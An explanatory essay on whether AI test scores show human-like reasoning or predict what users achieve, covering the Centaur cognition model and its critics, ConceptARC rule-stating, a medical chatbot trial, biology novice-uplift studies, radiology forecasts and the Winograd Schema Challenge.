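Correct answers show little about the method used, because every good method produces them. Mistakes are more informative, so researchers measure error consistency (κ), which is how much two systems' patterns of errors agree beyond chance. Geirhos and colleagues interpret zero, positive and negative values of κ as signs of independent, similar and opposite strategies, respectively.

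Suppose a person and a model each name the objects in ten photographs:

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Model | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |

Each is right on seven of the ten photographs, so they would agree by chance on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them. They agree on eight, which gives κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42 ≈ 0.52. This seems to suggest similar strategies.

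But photographs 9 and 10 may be so blurred that nobody could name the object. On the other eight, the person and the model agree 75% of the time, while 78% agreement would be expected by chance, so κ falls to about −0.14. All the apparent similarity then came from two photographs that any method would get wrong. A positive κ is therefore better evidence of shared reasoning when the shared mistakes are on items that other methods get right.

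### Centaur

A more ambitious approach is to match every choice people make, right or wrong. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a model called Centaur. Centaur is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned (trained further) on Psych-101, a set of written transcripts from 160 psychology experiments. About 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices in tasks such as memorising lists or working out which of two slot machines pays more. Each transcript gives the instructions, what the participant saw and chose, and any feedback. Training scored only the model's predictions of the choices, so Centaur learned to predict what a participant would do next.

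Binz and colleagues kept back 10% of the participants for testing. For each choice, they took the probability p that Centaur had given to the option the person picked, and calculated −ln p. The average of these values is the negative log-likelihood. It is zero for a model that is always certain and right, and 0.69 for one that gives each of two options a 50% chance. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had developed for particular tasks.

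| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine game with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Lower scores are better. On new participants, the scores mean that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The logic result is less impressive than the others. The questions came from the LSAT, which normally has five options, and giving each option a 20% chance would score 1.61. If the experiment kept that format, Centaur did better than Llama but no better than random guessing.

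Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison also put the specialised models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, but here each model used one set of parameters for everyone. Centaur, by contrast, could read a participant's earlier choices and adapt to that person's habits.

Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play some games alone, feeding its own choices back to it. In a slot-machine game called the horizon task, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. An equivalence test showed the difference was within the three-point margin the researchers had set. They concluded that a single model can capture human behaviour in many domains, and that the next step is to turn it into a unified theory of cognition. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur didn't yet point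 to such a theory, "at least not out of the box".

### Memory that no person has

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues tested Centaur outside the range of its training data. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur often recalled 256 correctly, as Bowers reports in a comment under the blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026). In a reaction-time task, it gave accurate responses in one millisecond, or in whatever time the researchers asked for. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers, Puebla and colleagues argue that the model lacks the most basic constraints on human thinking.

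The memory result is easy to explain, because the digits are in the text that Centaur receives and nothing in its design makes it forget them. Similarly, Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that language models now predict the next word much better than human readers, partly because the models have stronger short-term memory. Doing better than people can therefore be a sign that a model works differently from them.

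*Nature*, which had published the Centaur paper, rejected the critique. According to Bowers, the editor replied that the Centaur team had acknowledged that the model was not a theory and that nobody should expect it to replicate "extreme situations". A list of 256 digits is extreme, but people ordinarily forget most of a list that long. The paper describes Centaur as able to simulate people in "any experiment expressible in natural language", which surely includes repeating a list of digits. The result counts against that claim, though not against Centaur's accuracy on the kinds of choices it was trained on.

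### Taking the task away

Other critics suspected that Centaur was using a shortcut. People's choices often follow patterns, such as repeating the last choice, so a model might predict them without using the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that Centaur still beat specialised models with the task removed and only the earlier choices left. On other tasks, it did worse than the specialised models when the earlier choices were removed.

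Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without the instructions, and on two with only the participant's choices left. When they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J, Centaur didn't do so and still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models did. They concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions.

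The last test is weaker than it looks because Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur to predict participants, not to follow instructions. The rest of each transcript showed a participant who was not answering J every time, and a good predictor would expect that person to keep answering as before. Centaur also did significantly better with the original transcripts than with any of the altered ones, so it was using some of the information Liu and Ding had removed.

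*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports a broader test on eight smaller models trained the same way as Centaur. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance across 27 experiments. When the researchers also replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they got with vague phrases such as "a shape", the models did worse than chance. They did worse still when given little more than the earlier choices. Habit therefore can't explain most of these models' success, although it may explain Centaur's on particular tasks. The strangeness of the altered transcripts probably caused some of the drop, because a model that only lacked information could score at chance by giving every option equal probability.

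Centaur's developers did not respond when Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's results for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* A later paper by many of the same researchers, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), doesn't answer the critics directly but reports that Centaur's training also improved its predictions on new tasks. It also reports that the usual training that makes language models useful as assistants makes them worse at predicting people's choices, and that this effect is larger in newer models.

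### Predicting the next choice and playing the whole game

A model can accurately predict a person's choices one at a time and still fail to play as that person does. Suppose someone plays machine 1 for 54 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays machine 2 for the remaining 46. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a model that used this rule to play on its own would never switch machines, even after its machine stopped paying.

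Namazova and colleagues gave Centaur a game of this kind, in which machine 1 paid out 80% of the time for 50 rounds and 20% afterwards. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the choices of a simple learning program that adapts to the change. But when Centaur played alone, it adapted less than Llama, and in some runs it never switched.

Namazova and colleagues also tested the horizon task. People are more willing to try the less promising machine when they have many rounds left, since they can use what they learn. Centaur didn't show this effect when it played alone, even though Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task. The two findings may be compatible because they rest on different measures. Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and an estimated tendency to explore. Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur chose the better machine as the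 rounds went by, which is closer to what psychologists designed the task to detect. Similar total rewards don't show that Centaur explored for the same reasons as people.

### Does good prediction explain anything?

Someone with a long enough record of the tides can predict the next one without knowing that the moon affects them. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make this kind of objection to Centaur in *Not Even Wrong*. They argue that a theory of memory must rule some results out, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur could probably learn to predict that pattern just as well if it were in the data, so its success with real data is weak evidence for any particular account of how people think.

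Prediction can still help researchers find an explanation, as Binz and colleagues showed. In their example, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers used another AI model to generate a possible rule, in which people count the positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so the rule was missing something. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not, and found that people sometimes preferred a product with fewer positive ratings if a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule that weighed both considerations scored 71.7, and unlike Centaur it could be written down and understood.

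Oh and Gobet recommend using their own models in the same way, to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable and where existing theories fall short. This use doesn't require the models to think like people.

### Asking for the rule

Another way to investigate a model's method is to ask the model to describe it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An earlier paper, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023), found that GPT-4 did far worse than people on these puzzles.

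Beger and colleagues tested three models from 2025, giving them the grids as tables of numbers in which each number stood for a colour. They compared the results with earlier data from people who had seen the grids as pictures. The models and the people all had to state the rule, and the researchers judged whether it was the one the puzzle's designers intended.

| Solver | Puzzles solved | Solutions with an unintended or wrong rule |
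| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 73% | about 7% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 76% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | about 19% |

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's was to take the least common numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. Claude's rule gave the right answer only because of how the designers happened to number the colours.

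The difference between people and models is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for puzzles they had solved, because the rules were unclear or missing. People gave the intended rule for about 74% of their solutions, compared with at most about 73% for o3. If all the unclassified rules were shortcuts, about 26% of people's rules would be unintended or wrong, almost the same share as o3's. That is unlikely, but better human data could narrow the gap. People also never saw the colour numbers, so they couldn't have used them. Beger and colleagues accept that people given tables of numbers might take some of the same shortcuts, but they object to treating a high score on such tables as proof of human-like abstraction.

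When the models received pictures instead, they found the intended rule more often than their accuracy suggested. The best model, o3, solved 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini solved 6% and stated the rule for 24%, while Claude solved 7% and stated it for 14%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could recognise the rule and still draw the wrong answer.

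### Is the stated rule the one that was used?

A model may reach an answer one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues checked for this and found that the models' answers matched their stated rules in more than 90% of the cases they examined. But when two rules give the same answer, a match can't show which one the model used. In the puzzle about the middle colour, Claude could have picked the middle cell and then described its choice in terms of numbers. The stated rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, the rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

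People's explanations have the same weakness. Someone who sees the answer at a glance has to put the rule into words afterwards, and that description may be tidier than their actual reasoning. The 7% figure for people therefore also describes stated rules.

A better test is to change the puzzle so that the two rules give different answers. Suppose the row contains colours numbered 2, 5 and 8. The middle colour also has the second smallest number, so both rules give 5. If the experimenter renumbers the middle colour as 9, the intended rule gives 9 and Claude's rule gives 8. The answer then shows which rule fits, whatever explanation comes with it. In preliminary experiments on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two harder sets of puzzles in the same style, Beger and colleagues found signs that models depend on the standard numbering.

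## Does a high score predict what users achieve with the model?

A test score measures how well a model answers when an evaluator gives it a complete question and marks the reply. People who use a chatbot have to work out what to tell it, decide which parts of the reply matter and then act on them. They can make mistakes at any of these steps, so a model that beats experts on a test may still leave its users no better off.

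### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be relevant.

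The researchers then randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups could talk to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ for as long as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each participant responded to one or two scenarios, and each group gave 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports 47% for the control group. The chatbot users did clearly worse than the control group on this question, although the study's abstract describes them as no better. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval,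 1.45 to 2.13).

The models were much weaker at choosing what to do than at naming conditions. On their own, they picked the best course of action in 56.3% of cases, so users who received and followed their answers would still have chosen wrongly about 44% of the time. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between chatbot users and the control group. Guessing would have scored 20%. The gap between model and user was therefore about 13 percentage points for deciding what to do, compared with about 60 for naming a condition. Deciding what to do is arguably more important, because someone with a dangerous headache needs to get to hospital whether or not they can name the cause.

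### Where the right answers went missing

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much the models passed on to their users.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the best course of action when tested alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
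| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but users included one in their final answer only about a third of the time. Of the three models, Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions on its own and the best in conversation with users, although the differences in conversation are small enough to be due to chance.

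Some of the first loss occurred because users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, users gave only part of the necessary information in their opening message, and they mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

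The second loss came after the chatbot replied. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, 34.0% of them relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, 38.7% of them relevant. Users therefore did little better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

The scoring may explain part of this second loss. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and users listed fewer conditions than the chatbots had mentioned. But the same rule applied to the control group, so the rule doesn't obviously explain why people did worse with a chatbot than with a search engine.

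Medical training doesn't seem to ensure that people use an AI well. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which physicians did only slightly better with a language model. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

Developers who want to know how a medical chatbot will do with the public usually rely on a cheaper test than a trial, such as a multiple-choice medical exam. Bean and colleagues selected 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models usually reached the 60% pass mark. But a model's score on the questions for a scenario was largely unrelated to how well people did on that scenario with its help. In several cases, the model scored above 80% and its users scored below 20%.

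A second language model can also play the patient. The researchers gave a model each scenario, told it to consult one of the three chatbots, and had it answer the same questions as the human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the human results.

A simulation that overestimates people's accuracy would still be useful if it showed which scenarios were hardest for them. The researchers estimated how many percentage points human accuracy rose for each one-point rise in simulated accuracy. The estimates for choosing what to do ranged from 0.20 to 0.33, depending on the chatbot. Those for naming conditions ranged from −0.17 to −0.01, which suggests little or no relationship. Each estimate rests on only ten scenarios, so a moderate relationship is still possible, but the data rule out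 a one-for-one rise.

The simulated patients behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Running the same model ten times is more like interviewing one patient ten times than interviewing ten patients. Real participants varied much more. Some asked mainly narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, and one seems to have deliberately held back symptoms to test the chatbot's suggestions. A language model playing a patient probably also describes symptoms more clearly and completely than most people would, which makes the chatbot's task easier.

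*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the stage that test questions skip, in which a patient's vague worry is turned into a clear description. Patients often start with such a worry, or play down the symptom that matters most. A score on these questions doesn't measure whether the model can help patients describe their problem clearly.

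### Do newer chatbots close the gap?

The three chatbots in the trial date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but are unsure whether people using those models will do better too.

A much larger study by Google suggests that part of the gap is fixable. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms rather than a scenario, to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model not much newer than GPT-4o. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before suggesting a diagnosis. An answer counted as accurate if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one the user later reported from a clinician. Accuracy was about 28% higher on average for the four interviewing versions, and each did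 significantly better than the user-led one.

This addresses the first loss in the Oxford trial, when users leave out important symptoms, but not the second, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list rather than what users concluded from it. The study also had no group without a chatbot. The chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations (odds ratio 2.56), but like the psychiatrists who read PARRY's transcripts, the doctors couldn't ask their own questions.

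Other recent work also does not repeat the Oxford trial with better models. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 American adults either a basic chatbot or one designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. People who used the specialised versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Feeling prepared has some value, but the people a chatbot misled in the Oxford trial may have felt prepared too.

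Outside researchers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health in early 2026. According to Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research company, OpenAI replied that the study had judged single responses, whereas the product is meant for people who ask follow-up questions and add context. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also argues that the format of such tests affects how often a chatbot seems to fail. The objection is reasonable, but the Oxford results show that a conversation can make a chatbot's advice worse as well as better. Only a trial with real users would show which happens with ChatGPT Health.

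A trial in China comes closest to testing whether a high score predicts what users achieve with the model. Its registration, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, reports that the trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. The trial compares people using a DeepSeek model with people using a search engine, the model alone, and doctors. The researchers do not seem to have published the results yet.

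### Short-answer tests as stand-ins for danger

Safety evaluators face the same gap when they try to find out whether a model could help an untrained person do something dangerous, such as make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so developers have relied on written biology questions that experts find hard.

These tests were useful while models did badly on them, because a model that can't answer an expert's questions probably can't guide a beginner through the same work. But a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that models now outperform experts on most of these tests (METR, 2026). OpenAI's o3, for example, beat 94% of virologists on practical questions in their own specialties. A high score shows that the model can provide the information, but not that a beginner could get it and use it.

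Two studies from February 2026 looked at what beginners achieved. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), participants did all their work on a computer. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered mostly multiple-choice and short-answer questions, alternating between tasks with and without language models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with or without language models. Everyone could use the internet, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

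The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them (95% confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or by a factor of about 3.4, which is still a large gain. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On one set of virology questions, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without models. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models.

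As in the medical trial, models alone often scored higher than people using them. On two of the tests, models alone scored 49.2% and 60.5%, while novices using them scored 25.3% and 42.2%. Novices using the models beat the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, but a few participants had found its questions online, which may have raised the novices' scores.

Unlike the medical participants, these novices did far better with a model than without one. This may be because an internet search explains common illnesses quite well but gives a novice little help with questions that stump virologists. The questions also came fully written, so nobody had to work out which details to give the model. A novice who copied the model's answers would have scored about as well as the model, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The study therefore shows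 that people can get answers to expert questions from a model, which is only slightly more than showing that the model can answer them.

### The same kind of help in a laboratory

The second study tested whether beginners could do the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only. The participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers registered the main outcome, success at all three core tasks, in advance and assessed the results without knowing who had used a model.

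Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was on a task where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

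Because so few people completed the core tasks, the researchers also combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that AI models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks before stopping. These results suggest a modest benefit, but they are weaker evidence than the main outcome would have been, because the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

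### Why the two studies differ

The difference can't be due to newer models, because the two studies used largely the same ones, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Refusals probably don't explain it either, because the models used in the laboratory had their safety filters switched off.

Chance is a better candidate, because the laboratory trial had low statistical power and could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A modest improvement on each task could roughly double those odds. For example, if models raised the chance of success on each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%, the chance of completing all three would rise from 6.4%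 to 12.5%.

Still, models probably helped less in the laboratory than on the computer, so low power probably isn't the whole explanation. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, and a higher chance of detecting anything larger. Its odds ratio was 0.78 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 3.0), compared with 4.16 in the computer study. If the true ratios were equal, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about one time in 45, though this figure is rough because it rests on nine successes.

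Tacit skill, which people pick up by watching and practising and find hard to put into words, can explain only some of the results. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see how things are done. But models seemed to help most on a task that the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit skill, and more than half of the people without models managed that task anyway. On one of the hardest tasks, the models often gave wrong technical details, which is a failure of knowledge rather than dexterity. This suggests that the written tests had overstated the models' knowledge or had left out something the task required.

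Participants may also have used the models badly. Everyone had four hours of training, but 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Beginners may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did not succeed significantly more often on the one task with enough successes to check. That comparison is hard to interpret because struggling participants may have asked for more help.

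The users in the computer study were probably more skilled, since some had experience testing language models or writing prompts, but they still scored lower than the models did on their own. Poor use of the models therefore seems to reduce the benefit in both settings, and laboratory work adds further obstacles.

### What a null result can rule out

The laboratory trial was inconclusive about whether models help. Its confidence interval is so wide that the models could have multiplied the success rate by 2.6 or cut it by three-quarters.

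The trial estimates the success rates more precisely than the ratio between them. Of the 77 people given models, 4 succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 2% to 13%. This rules out that models of mid-2025 could turn most beginners like these into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks under these conditions. The trial is also evidence against a large absolute gain. The difference between the groups was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −10 to +7, which excludes the 15-point increase that METR's post gives as an example of a worrying future result.

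Whether that is reassuring depends on how large an effect would matter. An increase of seven points on a base of 6.6% would double the number of beginners who succeed. That might be a minor benefit to a company choosing a training tool, but it could be important to a government worried about a very rare and very harmful act.

The trial can't rule out effects on people it didn't include. A trained biologist could ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, so the models might help an expert more than a beginner, though they might also tell the expert less that is new. The results also don't show what someone could do with more time, help from other people or software built around a model. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and tackled the tasks separately, so their success rates may overstate what a beginner could do outside the trial.

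Above all, the result is about models from mid-2025. Four new leading models came out during the laboratory trial, and much more capable ones have followed. The METR post proposes running trials about twice a year to check how well quick written tests track what people can do with a model. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for one of the best-known written tests in biology, so money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such trials. The proposal assumes that developers can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, which they can't do once someone has downloaded the model's weights.

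## Has narrow parity misled forecasters?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, expected AI to read scans better than radiologists within five or ten years, and advised against training any more radiologists. Ten years later American hospitals were short of them. Forecasters have also underestimated AI. In 2022 a group with excellent track records gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the summer of 2025, and it reached that standard that summer.

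### The advice to stop training radiologists

Hinton told a conference in Toronto that it was "completely obvious" that AI would outdo radiologists within ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). Image recognition was improving quickly, and the first claims of superhuman accuracy on ImageNet had appeared the year before. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, found the argument compelling at the time and recalls that nobody on stage objected.

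The following year, a new result seemed to confirm this. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a model called CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. Developers have since produced many such tools. Knowable Magazine counts about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices as of early 2026, roughly three-quarters of them in radiology.

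The number of active radiologists in the United States nevertheless grew by about 10% over the decade, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez. In May 2026, 7,469 job advertisements were open, 1,470 of them more than 60 days old. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Mousa puts average pay that year at $520,000 and Quiroz-Gutierrez at $571,000, presumably from different surveys, but both say it was rising.

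Radiologists did adopt AI, though not with much enthusiasm. A 2024 estimate found that 48% used it at all, and AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* still puts the figure at about half in 2026. In a 2025 survey that Mousa cites, only 19% of respondents who had begun to try or use AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

### Why the jobs remained

One reason is that the models could do only part of the work of reading scans. Most look for one finding in one type of image, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything that is wrong, including things the referring doctor never asked about. Mousa reports that about 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together account for only a minority of scans. CheXNet's pneumonia result concerned one of the many conditions that a chest X-ray can show.

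The models also did worse on data unlike their training data. Developers usually train on images with a clear diagnosis and leave out those that are blurred, dark or taken at an odd angle. Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital, yet 38% of the models that reported their number of test sites in 2024 were tested at only one. A radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

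Forecasters in 2016 could have learned from an earlier generation of software. In trials in the 1990s, programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms seemed to help doctors find more cancers. American regulators approved the programs in 1998, and by 2010 doctors were using them on about 74% of mammograms. But when researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, they found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

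Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study, staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time on it, and the rest on supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and similar work. The share spent reading scans is probably higher for radiologists who work remotely and rarely deal with patients or colleagues.

That alone would not have protected their jobs. If AI had taken over all the reading, and the other work had grown in line with the number of scans, the same staff could have handled 1/0.64 ≈ 1.56 times as many scans. With no extra demand, hospitals would have needed about a third fewer radiologists. But demand tends to rise when scans become quicker or cheaper. Between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals replaced film with digital images and results came back sooner, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%. Quiroz-Gutierrez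 reports that radiology caseloads grew by another 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

Law and insurance would have slowed the replacement of radiologists even if the models had been perfect. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no physician has checked. Healthy employment among radiologists is therefore weak evidence that the models are poor. High test scores were also weak evidence that the jobs would go. The head of New York City's public hospitals said in 2026 that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", which AuntMinnie's article disputes.

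Some radiologists have lost work to AI. Gong, Li and Liu (2026), in *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, describe iKang, a Chinese company with more than 150 preventive-medicine branches that interprets 7–8 million images a year. It gave the first round of reading to AI and then needed fewer radiologists. Preventive screening is unusually repetitive, which suits narrow tools, and iKang could divide the reading into stages.

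Hinton has revised the forecast twice. In May 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. In June 2026 he called it "a bad prediction" in an interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. His first reason was that people would have more scans if more could be read. The forecast's ten years are up and physicians still read the scans, so the narrower forecast about image analysis has not come true on schedule either.

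Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis, which was within his expertise, from his advice about training, which also depended on hospitals, patients and the law. A doctor who ignored the advice and began a six-year residency in 2016 would have qualified in 2022, during a shortage. But that doctor may work into the 2050s, so the advice could still turn out better than it looks now.

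### A test of common sense

Hinton was forecasting what AI would do to a profession, while the designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge predicted what a machine would have to be able to do to pass their test. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test in a 2011 paper as an alternative to the Turing test. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, expanded the proposal the following year. In one puzzle, a trophy won't go into a suitcase "because it's too big", and the test-taker has to say which of the two is too big. The answer is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", the answer is the suitcase.

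Every puzzle has a twin of this kind, and the test uses one of the two at random. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right for one twin and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average. Levesque and colleagues also tried to make the puzzles "Google-proof". For example, they rejected a sentence about a racecar and a school bus because "fast" goes much more naturally with "racecar". They had designed what Dennett would call a quick probe, and they concluded that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly would very probably be behaving in a way that, in a person, we would say shows thinking.

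At first the puzzles seemed as hard as their designers had hoped. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six programs in a 2016 competition got 58% on a preliminary round of pronoun questions. The best score on the standard set of 273 sentences then rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% that November, close to the human score of about 95%.

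The successful programs were language models, which can estimate how probable a sentence is. So one way to solve the puzzle is to replace "it" with "the trophy", then with "the suitcase", and pick the more probable version. Researchers improved the scores by training models further on similar puzzles. The system that passed 90% had trained on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 puzzles written by crowd workers.

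Some of the original sentences contained clues to the answer. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and "I have to get it repaired." Ananya explains in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* that a model will have read about many more repaired roofs than repaired trees. Researchers found 37 sentences that a program could solve using such associations. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only 57%, so these associations can't account for the 90%.

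Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for subtler clues using a model that scored 89.7%. Removing the 37 sentences hardly changed its score. They then deleted both nouns, which left fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large" that nobody could answer sensibly. Something in the remaining words still helped the model, which picked the right noun 60.7% of the time from these fragments and 64.9% of the time when given only the part of the sentence containing the pronoun.

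They also gave credit only when the model solved both twins, which it did for 108 of the 136 pairs (79.4%). It made 28 errors in all, so each of the 28 failed pairs contained exactly one. In each of those pairs, the model chose the same noun for both sentences, as it would if it had ignored the word that changed.

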